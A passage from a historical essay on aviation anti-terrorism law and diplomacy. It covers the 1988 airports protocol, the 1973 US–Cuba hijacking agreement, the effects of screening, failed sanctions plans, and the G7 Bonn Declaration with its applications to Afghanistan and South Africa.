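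The United States had been a party since the convention entered into force. Because it did not extradite Posada, Article 7 required it to submit the case to its prosecutors, but they could have had honest doubts about evidence that was thirty years old and mostly abroad. An outsider cannot easily tell such doubts from political reluctance to try a veteran of the anti-Castro struggle. Cuba had retaliated soon after the bombing by withdrawing from its hijacking agreement with the United States.

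In this case the treaty was most effective in the first days, when the suspects were in a small state that did not want to keep them, and achieved much less once they were in countries where the case was politically awkward.

### Rome, Vienna and the airports protocol of 1988

On 27 December 1985, gunmen with assault rifles and grenades attacked travellers near the check-in counters of El Al, the Israeli airline, at the Rome and Vienna airports. They killed 19 people and wounded more than 100. They belonged to the Abu Nidal Organization, a Palestinian group that had broken with the PLO.

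A massacre in a terminal was not an offence under the Montreal Convention, because the attackers did not harm anyone on an aircraft in flight or damage an aircraft in service. Four of the seven gunmen died at the scene, and Italian and Austrian courts still convicted the other three under ordinary criminal law. An Italian court also convicted the organizer, Abu Nidal, in his absence, but he never served the sentence. A treaty on airport attacks is mostly useful against organizers like him and against gunmen who get away.

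At a conference in Montreal from 9 to 24 February 1988, states agreed on a protocol on airport attacks, a supplement to be read with the 1971 convention as a single treaty. The protocol relied on existing text even more than the 1971 convention had. The convention's articles on custody, prosecution and extradition applied automatically, so the delegates needed to add only a new offence and a rule on jurisdiction.

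FCDO's *Protocol for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts of Violence at Airports* (1991), a British government print of the treaty, defines the offence as using a "device, substance or weapon" at an airport serving international civil aviation to commit violence that causes or is likely to cause serious injury or death. The offence also covers using such means to disrupt the airport's services, or to destroy or seriously damage its facilities or an aircraft there that is not in service. The aircraft provision closes part of the gap left by the 1971 treaty's twenty-four-hour limit.

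The act must also endanger safety at the airport, or be likely to. Without this condition, shooting a business rival in the arrivals hall might be an international offence. The Netherlands, evidently wanting a clearer limit, declared on signing that it understood the rule on violence to cover only acts that cause or are likely to cause incidental death or serious injury among the general public, or users of international aviation in particular.

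Under the 1988 protocol, a state must have jurisdiction to try a suspect on its territory if it does not extradite him to the country where the attack took place. The protocol gives no comparable role to the countries whose citizens died, although the victims at an international airport may come from many countries.

More than 40 states signed on the last day of the conference, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Israel and Saudi Arabia. Hungary ratified first, in September 1988, and the protocol entered into force on 6 August 1989, just over seventeen months after the signing. The Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had ratified by then. Austria ratified only that December, and Italy in March 1990.

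States moved quickly after signing the protocol, but the conference took place more than two years after the shootings. By comparison, they had produced an entire convention within nineteen months of the 1970 bombings. The protocol now has 178 parties, according to ICAO's *Protocol for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts of Violence at Airports*, twelve fewer than the convention it supplements. In 2010 states drew up the Beijing Convention, which ICAO describes as modernizing and consolidating both treaties.

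## The 1973 US–Cuba agreement, passenger screening and the end of the hijacking wave

Neither the Hague nor the Montreal Convention bound Cuba, where most hijackers of American aircraft wanted to go until 1972. The United States had broken off diplomatic relations with Cuba in 1961, but in February 1973 the two governments made their own hijacking agreement through Swiss and Czechoslovak diplomats. Six weeks earlier, American airports had begun searching every passenger. Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counts 124 hijackings and attempts on American airliners from 1968 to 1972, but only 11 from 1973 to the autumn of 1976.

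### Cuba's offer of 1961 and the American draft of 1970

In August 1961 Cuba offered to return hijackers as well as aircraft, but the Kennedy administration refused. Later that month Che Guevara met Richard Goodwin, an aide to Kennedy, near Montevideo. Guevara denied that Cuba was behind the hijackings and, as Porat recounts, suggested that talks about them could serve as cover for negotiations on wider issues. The administration rejected that too. In September Congress made hijacking a federal crime, with penalties ranging from twenty years in prison to death, but the United States continued to welcome people who brought hijacked Cuban aircraft to Florida.

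By 1969 the United States had made a proposal to Cuba, and Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, reminded him that it had rejected "essentially the same proposal" in 1961. The United States had also suggested, through the Swiss embassy in Havana, that discontented Cubans could go home on the refugee flights that returned to Cuba empty, so that they would have no reason to hijack a plane. Cuba eventually took a limited number back through Mexico.

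On 16 September 1969 Cuba issued Law 1226, which allowed it to return hijackers to a state that claimed them, on the basis of "equality and reciprocity". Cuba kept the right to give asylum to someone who had hijacked an aircraft to escape death or grave repression. The law also covered illegal entry into Cuba and illegal departure from it. According to *Memorandum from the Assistant Legal Adviser for Inter-American Affairs (Feldman)*, American officials told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in July 1971 that they could not accept this provision. The United States did not regard leaving a country without permission as a crime.

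The American counter-offer was reciprocal in form but would have favored the United States in practice. Under the draft that Nixon approved in June 1970, each government would return hijackers on request, except for its own nationals and people to whom it granted asylum. William Rogers, the secretary of state, had told Nixon that he expected most hijackers from Cuba to qualify for asylum, so Cuba would have sent Americans home for trial while the United States kept most of the Cubans. Rogers was not hopeful, but in a paper that Kissinger passed to Nixon in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, he argued that if Castro backed away, Washington could at least expose him as insincere. Castro had said in April that governments wanting an agreement must accept the Cuban law "article by article without removing a single comma". Cuba did not respond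 to the draft.

Cuba had reasons to insist on reciprocity. People fleeing to Florida had taken Cuban aircraft and boats, and some had shot guards. The United States had put none of them on trial. Cuba also wanted to stop armed raids by exile groups. The Hague Convention would have done little about either problem, since it does not cover ships or raids and would have allowed American prosecutors to drop a case against a Cuban refugee.

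Porat quotes two Cuban officials to explain why Cuba stayed outside the Hague Convention. President Osvaldo Dorticós said that ratification would not prevent hijacking, whose roots lay in the Vietnam War and the treatment of Black Americans. Claudio Rey Morina, who led the Cuban delegation at the 1970 ICAO Assembly, said that only bilateral agreements between equals could work. Both statements predate the Hague Convention, and Porat's references for Dorticós date from 1968, when the treaty awaiting ratification was the Tokyo Convention. The statements are therefore evidence of a general preference for bilateral agreements rather than an objection to the Hague text.

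Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, told officials that ratifying the Hague Convention would be meaningless without Cuba and would mislead the public into thinking something was being done. Feldman answered that hijackers were taking more and more American aircraft to other countries, and that an international consensus might influence Cuba.

### Southern Airways and the Swiss channel

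In November 1971 a man using the name D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in ransom and disappeared. Landes counts seventeen more attempts of this kind, all of which failed. Three of the hijackers died and the authorities caught the rest.

On 10 November 1972 three fugitives seized a Southern Airways DC-9 carrying 31 passengers and crew after it left Birmingham, Alabama. They demanded $10 million. When the airline produced only $2 million, they threatened to crash the aircraft into a nuclear facility at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They wounded the co-pilot and a few passengers. They eventually flew to Havana, where the Cubans arrested them and returned the money to the airline.

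These hijackers had no political attachment to Cuba. In Porat's account, they went there because it had no extradition agreement with the United States, and the Cuban government worried about attracting more people like them. It feared a disaster that would damage its reputation. It was also trying to restore relations with Latin American governments, and being known for sheltering hijackers would not help.

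Within days Radio Havana announced that Cuba was ready for a broad agreement. Cuban and Swiss officials first met on 25 November, and the Cubans brought a draft, according to *Memorandum From Serban Vallimarescu of the National Security Council Staff* (1973). Earlier talks had broken down because Cuba also wanted the United States to return illegal exiles, including those already there, and to stop émigré raids. The final text partly met these concerns but applied only to future acts, so it did not threaten Cubans who had already settled in the United States.

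On 20 December Cuba's vice foreign minister told Silvio Masnata, the Swiss ambassador, that the remaining differences did not appear insurmountable. Cuban lawyers were still studying whether a state should be free to choose between returning a hijacker and trying him. *Information Memorandum from Assistant Secretary of State for Inter-American Affairs (Meyer)* reports that Masnata assured the vice minister that the United States would not ask Cuba to change its laws, and noticed that this caught the vice minister's attention.

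### Return or try

On 15 February 1973 Rogers exchanged notes with the Czechoslovak chargé d'affaires in Washington, who represented Cuba, while Masnata exchanged notes with the foreign minister in Havana. The agreement took effect that day, 82 days after the first meeting.

The *Exchange of notes constituting an agreement relating to hijacking of aircraft* (United Nations, 1974) covers anyone who seizes or diverts an aircraft or ship registered in one country and brings it to the other. The country where the hijacker arrives must either return him for trial or bring him before its own courts for the offence that carries the most severe penalty in the circumstances. This is stricter than the Hague Convention, which only requires a country to submit the case to its prosecutors. If the act is not a crime in the country where he arrives, that country must send him back unless the offence is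 minor. The receiving country must also let passengers, crew, aircraft and ransom money continue or return.

The agreement resolved the dispute over asylum by letting each government choose between returning a hijacker and trying him. The United States did not have to hand Cuban hijackers over to Castro's courts, but it could no longer let them go free. Each government also had to punish people who used its territory to organize attacks on the other country or on ships and aircraft travelling to or from it. Cuba had wanted this protection against exile groups, and no multilateral aviation treaty offered it.

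The memorandum does not contain the word "asylum". A state may consider "extenuating or mitigating circumstances" only if all of the following apply:

- The authorities were seeking the hijacker for strictly political reasons.
- He was in real and imminent danger of death.
- He had no other viable way of leaving the country.
- No one extorted money or injured a passenger, crew member or anyone else in the hijacking.

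Vallimarescu told the White House that this wording left asylum possible, and Porat reads it the same way. It could also mean only a lighter sentence. Either way, the Cubans who killed a guard during their escape in 1960 would have had to face a court.

### What survived the Cubana bombing

The agreement was to last five years, and either side could end it with six months' notice. By August 1976 Cuba was complaining about how the United States applied it, including in several cases of stolen vessels. The United States replied that the Coast Guard had recovered two of the vessels, according to the State Department's *Message From the Department of State to the Swiss Embassy in Havana*.

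On 15 October 1976, nine days after the bombing of Cubana flight 455, Castro accused American agencies of involvement in the attack and gave notice that Cuba would end the 1973 agreement. In a second *Message From the Department of State to the Swiss Embassy in Havana*, the United States denied any part in the bombing and called his decision "unjustified and arbitrary". The agreement lapsed on 15 April 1977.

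Cuba returned no hijackers under the agreement while it was in force, according to Leich (1983), in *Contemporary Practice of the United States Relating to International Law*. Landes had assumed in 1978 that Cuba was returning them. So if the agreement deterred anyone from hijacking a plane to Havana, it must have done so because they feared extradition or a Cuban prison.

Some of the cooperation outlasted the agreement. Cuba returned two hijackers in September 1980, and when Washington asked for information in 1983, it supplied a list of names and sentences going back more than three years. It had no treaty obligation to do either. Porat adds that contacts made during the talks later helped the Carter administration slightly improve relations with Havana.

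### From profiles to searching everyone

American airports had started with selective screening. A Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) task force set up in February 1969 combined a behavioural profile of hijackers with a metal detector (Reighard and Dailey, 1978, *Task force deterrence of air piracy*). The profile had about a dozen characteristics, which officials tried to keep secret. According to Landes, these included being a man between 15 and 55, buying a one-way ticket and paying in cash. In 1970 the major airlines began to use weapon detectors on passengers who fitted the profile. Late that year armed marshals began to fly on selected routes, and their number peaked at about 1,200.

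In January 1972 the FAA ordered airlines to tighten screening of all passengers, but they could comply by using just the hijacker profile or an identity check. From August they had to search anyone who fitted the profile before boarding. From 5 January 1973 they had to screen every passenger and carry-on bag electronically for weapons, and a month later the FAA required local police at every checkpoint.

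Reason's *Skyjackings Like the Egypt Air Takeover Tuesday Were Once Common* attributes the order for metal detectors and guards to the Southern Airways hijackers' threat to hit a nuclear plant. The same hijacking therefore seems to have prompted both universal screening and the talks with Cuba, which is one reason their effects are so hard to separate.

### How much was screening and how much was the treaty

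Landes assumed that a potential hijacker weighs the rewards of success against the risk of capture and prison. He estimated how the number of hijackings per quarter and the time between hijackings varied with the proportion of hijackers caught, their chance of imprisonment and the length of their sentences. From 1968 to 1972 there were 124 hijackings, and the capture rate averaged 45 per cent. He calculated that a rate of 80 per cent would have prevented 68 to 78 of them.

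Landes then used the pattern up to 1972 to forecast how many hijackings would have occurred without universal screening or any further rise in the capture rate. He estimated that there would have been 41 to 60 additional hijackings between 1973 and 1976, although his summary gives an upper figure of 67. He attributed about 55 per cent of the reduction to screening before boarding and the rest to the greater risk of capture once a hijacking had begun.

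Any effect of the treaty falls in the second part. But only a quarter of hijackers were trying to reach Cuba in 1972, down from 96 per cent in 1969. If that share had stayed the same, the treaty would account for roughly a ninth of the hijackings prevented. That estimate is probably too low, because extortionists such as the Southern Airways hijackers used Havana as a refuge, and closing it may have discouraged people who did not particularly want to live in Cuba. The effect attributed to screening and the risk of capture in Landes's forecast also includes the effect of anything else that changed around the start of 1973. For example, a modification to the rear doors of the Boeing 727 and DC-9 stopped them opening in flight, which made parachute escapes much more dangerous.

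Landes considered the cost of screening enormous. He estimates that security spending rose by a net $194 million from 1973 to 1976, or between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking prevented, without counting passengers' time. The increase was about 26 cents per passenger. He calculates that it would be worth paying if the average hijacking victim suffered harm equivalent to losing about $77,000 to $219,000.

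### Imitation

Landes also considered whether hijacking was a fad that would have ended anyway. He used the number of hijackings outside the United States as a measure of the fad, and estimated that halving that number during the peak years would have reduced American hijackings by only 15 to 19 per cent.

Holden's 1986 study casts doubt on this measure, because foreign hijackings would not capture most of the imitation he found. According to the summary in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005), American hijackers between 1968 and 1972 responded to successful hijackings at home but not to incidents abroad. Each successful hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, with a median delay of 60 days, and each successful extortion led to an average of two, with a median delay of 44 days. Imitation accounted for 53 per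 cent of the rate of transport hijackings and 85 per cent of the rate of extortion hijackings.

Imitation and deterrence are compatible, however, because Holden found that failed hijackings did not lead to imitation. By his estimates, a wave of extortion hijackings could sustain itself only while at least half succeeded. Better security would therefore prevent some hijackings directly and others by leaving fewer successes to imitate. Holden's data end in 1972, so he could not test whether the 1973 measures had this effect.

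### A longer series

Dugan and colleagues assembled a list of 1,101 attempts worldwide from 1931 to 2003 and analysed 826 of them, all before 1986. They used a hazard model, which estimates how the chance of another attempt at any given moment changes when a new policy begins. They treated metal detectors, police at checkpoints and the US–Cuba agreement as one policy that started on 5 February 1973, because the three came too close together to separate. (They date the agreement twelve days too early and credit Sweden with brokering it.) Their coefficients imply these changes:

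| Hijacking attempts | Cases | Change in the rate after February 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 826 | 61% lower |
| Flights from the United States | 265 | 80% lower |
| Flights from elsewhere | 556 | 48% lower |
| Diverted to Cuba | 272 | 62% lower |
| Terrorist | 123 | 47% lower, not statistically significant |
| Not terrorist | 700 | 63% lower |

The drop was largest for flights from the United States, where the new rules applied, which supports the view that the 1973 measures worked. But the drop elsewhere is hard to attribute to American screening, since other countries introduced metal detectors gradually and at different times. The study has no data on foreign security policies, so it cannot separate the effect of screening abroad from a general decline.

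Hijackings of American flights did not fall after the looser screening order of January 1972, and even rose for a time. Dugan and colleagues suggest that metal detectors and police were easier for would-be hijackers to notice than this looser screening. Another possibility is that the order did not stop many guns, because airlines could satisfy it with an identity check.

They also find that attempts to hijack planes to Cuba fell by about a third after Cuba made hijacking a crime, which they date to October 1970. This result is less certain, because the Cuban law, Law 1226, dates from September 1969. American air marshals also began flying in the last quarter of 1970, so the drop may be partly due to them.

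### Terrorists and substitution

Dugan and colleagues conclude that the policies did not affect terrorist hijackings, but their table supports a weaker claim. The estimated fall for terrorists is sizeable but imprecise, because there were only 123 cases, and the difference between terrorists and other hijackers is not statistically significant. The categories also overlap. For example, the study codes the Southern Airways hijacking as terrorism, extortion and transport to Cuba. Fahey and colleagues (2011) used an updated version of the data, running to 2007, but they ask whether the circumstances of terrorist hijackings differ from those of others, which does not settle what ended the wave.

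Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) tested whether four policies introduced between 1973 and 1986, including metal detectors, tighter embassy security and the American air strike on Libya, changed the course of attacks over time. They judged metal detectors the most successful. A companion article, *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley 1990), reported that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased other kinds of hostage-taking. Enders and Sandler (1993) modelled several kinds of attack together and again found that terrorists had switched methods. Landes's estimate of the cost of each hijacking prevented ignores this switching, so it overstates what screening achieved against terrorists, though probably not against people who only wanted a flight to Havana.

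The companion article also found that international agreements had no discernible effect on terrorism, but this is weak evidence that the aviation treaties failed. A test for a sudden break in the number of attacks suits metal detectors, which arrived at every American airport on one known date. It is less suited to the Hague Convention, because states joined one at a time over many years, and Cuba had not yet joined when the article appeared.

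## Why rival blocs agreed on the treaties but not on enforcement, 1970–1982

The treaties attracted governments that agreed on little else. The United States, the Soviet Union, Israel and Jordan were all among the first 15 parties to the Hague Convention. But in 1972 and 1973 governments rejected an American draft treaty on terrorism and every plan to penalize states that shelter hijackers. These failures make it possible to test the usual explanations for the earlier agreement.

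### The Soviet change of policy

On 15 October 1970 Pranas Brazinskas and his son Algirdas, both Lithuanians, hijacked Aeroflot flight 244 between two cities in Soviet Georgia. The father handed a flight attendant a note ordering the pilot to fly to Turkey and stop using the radio. The crew resisted, and the attendant, nineteen-year-old Nadezhda Kurchenko, was killed in the shooting that followed. The pilot and another crew member were injured. The pilot landed at Trabzon, in Turkey.

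*Article Review 121* (Gilbert, 2019), a review of the historian Erik Scott's study of the case, describes this as the first successful hijacking in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government never got the two men back. They sought asylum in Turkey, Italy, Venezuela and finally the United States, and in 1974 a Soviet court sentenced the father to death in his absence.

Before 1970 the Soviet Union had stayed out of the Tokyo Convention and ICAO. Scott argues that it wanted to decide for itself what counted as air piracy. By December 1970 its delegates at The Hague were arguing, like the Americans, that hijacking is never a political offence, and were asking for mandatory extradition.

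Kurchenko's death in the Brazinskas hijacking probably hardened a Soviet policy that was already changing. The Soviet Union joined ICAO on 14 November 1970. Under the Chicago Convention, membership begins thirty days after a state gives notice, so Moscow must have sent its notice by about the day of the hijacking. It already had reasons to join. Aeroflot had been flying to New York since 1968, and Soviet citizens had tried to hijack aircraft before. Poulantzas's *The Hague Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft* mentions two Armenians sentenced to death for an attempt in 1961, and the Leningrad plot dates from June 1970.

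The United States had changed its mind in much the same way once hijackers began to take its own aircraft. Losses on both sides explain why the two governments wanted a treaty, but not why they could agree on one or why so many states with few hijackings also joined.

### Terms that both sides could accept

Each bloc may have held hijackers whom the other wanted, but the Hague Convention did not arrange an exchange, since a government could prosecute the hijackers it held instead of returning them. Western countries certainly held people whom communist governments wanted. In 1970 a Danish court sentenced a Pole to six years for hijacking an airliner to Copenhagen, and a West German court gave a Czechoslovak couple two and a half years and eighteen months for forcing one to Munich. But the hijackers whom Washington wanted were mostly in Cuba. According to Zoller's *Criminalizing Insurgents*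 (2018), a history based partly on State Department files, the American officials who took the problem to ICAO hoped that a multilateral treaty would put pressure on Havana.

ICAO helped the blocs agree because it already existed and dealt only with civil aviation. The American negotiators were mainly lawyers concerned with Cuba, and the State Department's Middle East bureau took no part. Liberation movements had no seat. Political disputes still reached ICAO. In December 1968 Israeli forces raided Beirut airport and destroyed fourteen aircraft belonging to Arab-owned airlines, and Arab governments then tried to exclude Israel from ICAO. They failed, but the dispute was still recent when the subcommittee on hijacking first met in February 1969.

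At that meeting the Tunisian and Algerian delegates objected to any rule that would force them to hand over Palestinians. The British and French delegates also rejected compulsory extradition, and most of the subcommittee thought a state should be free to decide whether to prosecute. The Americans then offered "extradite or prosecute" as a compromise, which was much less than they wanted but at least kept states from ignoring the crime.

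Defining the crime by the act made this compromise easier. In August 1969 two Palestinians hijacked a TWA airliner to Damascus. Syria freed the hijackers but kept two Israeli passengers, and demanded two of its own captured air force pilots in return. The International Committee of the Red Cross carried out the exchange in December. Syria was treating a hijacking as part of a war, which the American lawyers wanted to prevent. The Hague definition concerns only force or threats on board, so governments did not have to settle this argument. The minister told the UK Parliament that Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, had voted for the treaty, which it could do without conceding anything about the Palestinian cause.

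Pilots and airlines pushed for stricter measures than governments adopted. The international pilots' federation threatened to boycott Algeria in August 1968, while Israeli passengers from the El Al flight were in custody there. At ICAO, the unions and trade associations lobbied for strict rules with no political offence exception. Zoller finds that they had limited influence because delegates paid attention mainly to other governments, and the final text did not remove the exception. Airline lobbying did help put hijacking on the agenda. In 1968 Knut Hammarskjöld, director of the airlines' trade association, asked the ICAO Assembly to take it up.

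The duties were also cheap, since a state did not have to extradite or convict anyone and faced no penalty for a breach.

### The American draft after Munich

On 5 September 1972 members of Black September, a Palestinian group, took Israeli athletes hostage at the Munich Olympics, and eleven Israelis died. Twenty days later the United States submitted a draft convention on international terrorism to the UN General Assembly.

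The draft covered anyone who unlawfully killed, seriously injured or kidnapped another person, provided that the act crossed borders in some way, fell outside military hostilities between armed forces, and was intended to damage a state's interests or win concessions from it. A state that found a suspect would have had to extradite him or submit the case to its prosecutors, as under the Hague Convention.

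So the American draft imposed no heavier formal duty than the one about 74 states had voted for in 1970, but its offence was far broader and depended partly on political purpose. A liberation movement could give up hijacking and still fight, whereas the draft could have applied to much of what such movements did outside their own countries. It also left violence by governments to other rules. Arab and African states that supported armed movements in Palestine, southern Africa and the Portuguese colonies insisted on discussing the causes of violence as well.

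On 18 December the General Assembly passed a different resolution by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against the resolution, which affirmed the legitimacy of national liberation struggles and referred terrorism to a committee of 35 states. The committee met in 1973 but could not agree on any recommendations. The United Nations Secretariat's study for the debate had listed a discouraging precedent, the League of Nations' 1937 terrorism convention, which only India had ever ratified.

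Zoller concludes that other governments accepted the American approach when it dealt with specific violent acts, but contested it once the United States applied it to terrorism as a whole. The General Assembly's next treaty, a convention on attacks against diplomats adopted by consensus in December 1973, supports her conclusion. It again included a duty to extradite or prosecute, and it covered a short list of acts against people whom every government needs to protect. The Assembly still stated in its resolution that the convention could not prejudice the right to self-determination.

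The diplomats convention also suggests that ICAO was not essential to agreement. The UN General Assembly adopted that treaty, which covered a narrow offence, just after rejecting one on terrorism. Using a technical forum probably made agreement faster and easier.

### The failure at Rome

The Rome meetings of 1973 are a better comparison in some respects, because they involved the same organization and offences but different consequences. On 19 June 1972 the international pilots' federation called a 24-hour stoppage to demand action against countries that harboured hijackers. That month the ICAO Council told its legal bodies to work on joint measures. The United States and Canada proposed a treaty that would let states jointly suspend air services to a country that failed to deal with a hijacker as the Hague Convention required.

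The plan met resistance well before Rome. France and the Soviet Union were among the governments that regarded sanctions as a matter for the UN Security Council, which has express power under the UN Charter to interrupt air links. (The Council used it against Libya in 1992.) By the time an extraordinary ICAO Assembly and a diplomatic conference opened together in Rome on 28 August 1973, delegates had several weaker or different plans before them:

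- The Nordic countries wanted experts to investigate complaints and make recommendations, without sanctions.
- Other Western European governments wanted to write duties on hijacking into the Chicago Convention, so that its existing penalties could apply.
- The Soviet Union again sought mandatory extradition.

None won the support it needed. The meetings ended on 21 September without a new treaty or an amendment.

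Nearly all the conditions said to have produced the Hague Convention were still in place in 1973. Both blocs had lost aircraft or crew, Western countries still held hijackers from the East, the forum was again ICAO, and the definition of the offence was no longer in dispute. Pilots were applying more pressure than in 1970, but it still did not produce sanctions. Porat emphasizes détente between Washington and Moscow in explaining why the Nixon administration wanted to settle smaller disputes, but détente cannot have been enough either, because it was then at its height.

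The main difference was that enforcing a treaty required more of a government than complying with it. A government needed only a criminal law and some paperwork to submit a case to prosecutors. To enforce the treaty against others, it had to stop its own airline's flights, break or renegotiate agreements, and quarrel with a country whose oil or votes it might need. It also had to accept that others might one day do the same to it.

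An incident in the Middle East complicates this comparison. On 10 August 1973, Israeli fighters intercepted an airliner after it left Beirut and forced it to land in Israel to search for the PFLP's leader, George Habash. The Assembly began by condemning Israel, and many delegates saw no reason to punish states for sheltering hijackers if states could seize airliners themselves. Sanctions might have won slightly more support without the interception. But France and the Soviet Union had objected to them before it happened, and the Soviet demand for extradition had already failed at The Hague.

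Of the six explanations, the evidence therefore best supports a narrow offence and a duty that was easy to meet, though neither was enough alone. Governments did not agree on the American draft of 1972, which imposed an easy duty but defined the offence broadly, or on the plans for sanctions, which covered a narrow offence but demanded more of states. Shared losses were probably necessary too, since governments would otherwise have had little reason to negotiate, but they did not secure agreement in either case. The evidence is weakest for pilots' boycotts and for an exchange of hijackers.

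### The Bonn Declaration of July 1978

With no treaty on sanctions, a small group of rich countries tried to act on its own. The G7, an annual meeting of the leaders of the United States, Japan, West Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada, had begun as a forum on the economy, but at its Bonn summit in July 1978 the leaders adopted a statement on hijacking. *The Group of 7 and International Terrorism* (Blumenau, 2016) shows from archival records that terrorism did not appear in the West German or American preparatory papers. Takeo Fukuda, the Japanese prime minister, proposed the statement, Pierre Trudeau of Canada took it up, and the leaders discussed the wording over lunch.

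They had several recent attacks in mind. In October 1977 Palestinian hijackers working with the Red Army Faction, a West German group, had taken the Lufthansa airliner *Landshut* to Mogadishu, where German commandos freed the hostages. A few weeks earlier the Japanese Red Army had seized a Japanese jet, and other governments had criticized Tokyo for giving in to the hijackers. In May 1978 the Red Brigades had murdered Aldo Moro, a former Italian prime minister.

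Jimmy Carter later wrote that Libya was the main target, that each of the seven had privately threatened Muammar Gaddafi with a cut in air traffic, and that Gaddafi immediately stopped supporting hijackers. Blumenau found no evidence for this in the German, British or American archives.

The declaration applies when a country refuses to extradite or prosecute hijackers, or does not return the aircraft. In that case, according to the G7 Information Centre's *Statement on Air-Hijacking* (1978), the seven governments "shall take immediate action to cease all flights to that country". They would also act to halt all incoming flights from that country and any by its airlines from elsewhere. The American record, the American Presidency Project's *Bonn Economic Summit Conference Joint Statement on International Terrorism* (1978), has "should" instead of "shall". The difference had no legal effect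 because the seven regarded the text as a statement of aspiration, not a treaty.

The threat had force because the seven countries together accounted for roughly 70 per cent of airline passengers in the non-communist world. A country cut off from all of them would lose most of its air links with the West. The seven could also act without the approval of the governments that had blocked sanctions in Rome. Even doubters expected some deterrent effect, according to the JTA news agency report *Mixed reactions to anti hijack move*.

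But the leaders had left much unsettled. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Questions Arising Out of the Bonn Statement on Air Hijacking* (1978), a confidential British paper, asks whether the seven would act against a country that merely refuelled a hijacked aircraft, and what they would do if a country gave a hijacker "an absurdly small sentence". Helmut Schmidt and Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, the West German and French leaders, had wanted action over refuelling. Under the Hague Convention, a lenient sentence was fairly clearly not a breach. The declaration carried a much heavier penalty but was vaguer about when it would apply.

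West Germany and the United States then asked other governments to join. Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the German foreign minister, predicted a snowball effect. By September 1978, 26 countries had reacted favourably, some only in private, and 31 were more reluctant, including the Soviet Union. Tanzania and Nigeria openly opposed the declaration. By May 1979 only 14 countries outside the G7 had publicly committed themselves, among them Australia, Gabon, Iceland and the Philippines. The Netherlands, Switzerland, Spain and the Scandinavian countries stayed out for fear of harming their airlines. The Netherlands also resented a policy that larger countries had settled without it.

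In June 1979 the G7 leaders announced in Tokyo that they had agreed on procedures for prompt implementation, according to the G7 Information Centre's *Press Release on Airhijacking* (1979). According to Blumenau, however, officials had named the offices that would contact one another in a crisis and had started on guidelines, but had no workable mechanism. Their working group had met for the last time in May, and they soon stopped asking other countries to join.

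### The legal objection

Scheduled international flights depend on agreements between governments. Either government can usually withdraw, but only after giving notice, often a year. A government that stopped flights overnight would therefore break its agreement unless it had a legal excuse. France argued that the seven first had to amend these agreements, and it also feared for its airline. The West German foreign ministry calculated that full implementation would require changing about 80 bilateral and multilateral treaties, all with parliamentary approval, and take at least eight years.

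Airlines from third countries raised a harder problem. If a Swiss airliner flew to London from a country that sheltered hijackers, Britain would have to turn it away, even though Switzerland had done nothing to lose its rights.

The other six did not accept that they had to rewrite their agreements first. Their best argument was that a state which breaks an obligation cannot demand that the states it has wronged keep theirs. In December 1978 an arbitral tribunal accepted this reasoning in an air services dispute between the United States and France, provided the response was proportionate. For hijacking, the argument works only against a party to the Hague Convention, since a state that never joined has broken no promise. It also depends on the duty being owed to every party, including those whose aircraft and citizens were not involved, and it does not justify turning away the innocent Swiss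 airliner.

Officials of the seven noted in 1979 that no government had objected to the threat of a boycott, and took this as a sign that the world accepted its legality. This was weak evidence, because nobody had carried out the threat. An earlier ban by India had led to litigation. On 30 January 1971 two Kashmiri militants hijacked an Indian airliner to Lahore. Pakistan gave them asylum, and they blew up the aircraft in February. India closed its airspace to Pakistani aircraft, and Pakistan complained to the ICAO Council. India asked the International Court of Justice to rule that the Council had no power to hear the complaint, and lost in 1972.

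### Afghanistan and South Africa

In March 1981 hijackers opposed to Pakistan's military government took a Pakistan International Airlines flight to Kabul and later to Damascus. They murdered a Pakistani diplomat on board, and Pakistan released more than fifty prisoners to free the other hostages. In a statement of 20 July, published by the Reagan Library (1981), the G7 leaders accused the Afghan government of giving the hijackers refuge and declared it in "flagrant breach" of the Hague Convention, "to which Afghanistan is a party". They proposed to suspend all flights to and from the country unless it complied at once.

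The leaders therefore relied on Afghanistan's own treaty obligation, which met part of the legal objection. Britain, France and West Germany met the rest by giving a year's notice that November to end their air agreements with Afghanistan. The links ended late in 1982, some twenty months after the hijacking, so the response was not the "immediate action" described. This lawful method would have been much more expensive against a country with busy routes.

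Blumenau points out that the seven risked little. Few Western passengers flew to Afghanistan after the Soviet invasion of 1979, and the boycott embarrassed a government that Moscow had installed. The case shows that the declaration could produce a boycott when the target was isolated and already an opponent, but it is poor evidence of what the seven would have done to an oil exporter.

South Africa had more to lose. On 25 November 1981, mercenaries led by Mike Hoare failed to overthrow the government of Seychelles and escaped to Durban in an Air India airliner. South Africa, a party to the Hague Convention, released 39 of the 44 men without charge and charged the other five only with kidnapping. Seychelles and the United States threatened to apply the Bonn Declaration. South Africa then tried nearly all the men for hijacking, and in July 1982 a court convicted 42 and sentenced Hoare to ten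 years.

Blumenau credits the threat with this reversal. The threat was credible because South Africa's long-distance routes depended heavily on Western Europe and the United States, and its government could give way before any public sanctions began. The outcry abroad over the releases added to the pressure. African governments, the Soviet bloc and the West could all agree that mercenaries who had tried to overthrow an African government belonged in court, so no one needed to settle whether these hijackers were freedom fighters.

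## Bombs in checked baggage after Air India 182 and Pan Am 103

The screening that spread after 1973 kept many guns out of the cabin but did little to keep bombs out of the hold. A bomb in the hold brought down a TWA airliner off Greece in September 1974 with 88 people aboard. In 1985, airport security in Canada and elsewhere still concentrated on hijackers.

### An unaccompanied suitcase at Vancouver

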